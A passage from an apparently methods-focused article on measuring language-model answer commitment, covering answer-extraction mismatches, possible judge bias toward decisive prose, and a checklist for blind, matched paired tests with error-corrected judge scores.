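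Even on mathematics problems, an answer taken from one marked place in a response may not represent the whole response. Chang and colleagues found that one model, trained to report its answer after hash marks, put a correct value in a box but a wrong one after the hash marks on 67 of 500 problems. In one response, it worked out −50 and then reported 50.

Judges may also favour decisive prose, which would affect both quality scores and commitment labels. Tu and colleagues warn that small changes in the order of options or the placement of instructions can move a judge's scores by as much as the gains that researchers report, but they do not measure a preference for decisive writing. A team could test for one by writing two responses with the same facts, one recommending the new design outright and the other recommending it conditionally. A good judge should score the conditional response higher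 on a request where the condition matters, and the outright one higher on the strengthened version with 15,000 visitors for each design.

### Checks for a paired test

Most of these errors are cheap to detect if the team plans for them before it collects the responses.

- Use a format-neutral prompt for both versions, and check the model's template for hidden requests, like the one in Lyu's study. Repeating the test with one or two rewordings also helps. Chang and colleagues did this with their hash-mark instruction, and the same four of five training runs got worse at following it under every wording.

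- Match the conditions. Both checkpoints need the same number of responses per request, the same sampling settings and the same token limit, with a separate label for unfinished responses. The problems should be new enough that the model can't have seen them in training.

- Have people label responses without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. Chang and colleagues used two annotators from outside the project, who first recorded what each response committed to and only later saw the right answer. A third person settled disagreements, and cases that remained unclear widened the published range instead of dropping out. For 200 pairs and three checkpoints (the starting model, the verifier run and the control), there are 1,200 responses, or about 20 hours of work per annotator at a minute each. Boxes could give away the checkpoint, so the annotators should see plain text.

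- Use two readers that are likely to make different errors. Lyu's first two language-model readers agreed on 98.2% of the responses, but both were Claude models, as was the one that settled disagreements, so they may share blind spots. A judge from another company or a rule-based extractor would be a stronger second opinion.

- Measure the judge's errors separately for each version and checkpoint. With 100 human labels per cell and an error rate of 12%, the margin is about 6 points. The team can then estimate the true rate as

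$$c = \frac{\hat{c} - m}{1 - a - m}.$$

- Store every response and score it again. Lyu's main set of responses took about 30 GPU-hours to generate, but all of the extractor scoring ran on a laptop. The team can remove boxes, bold type and headings from the stored responses and run the judge a second time. If the measured rise in commitment shrinks, part of it came from the formatting.
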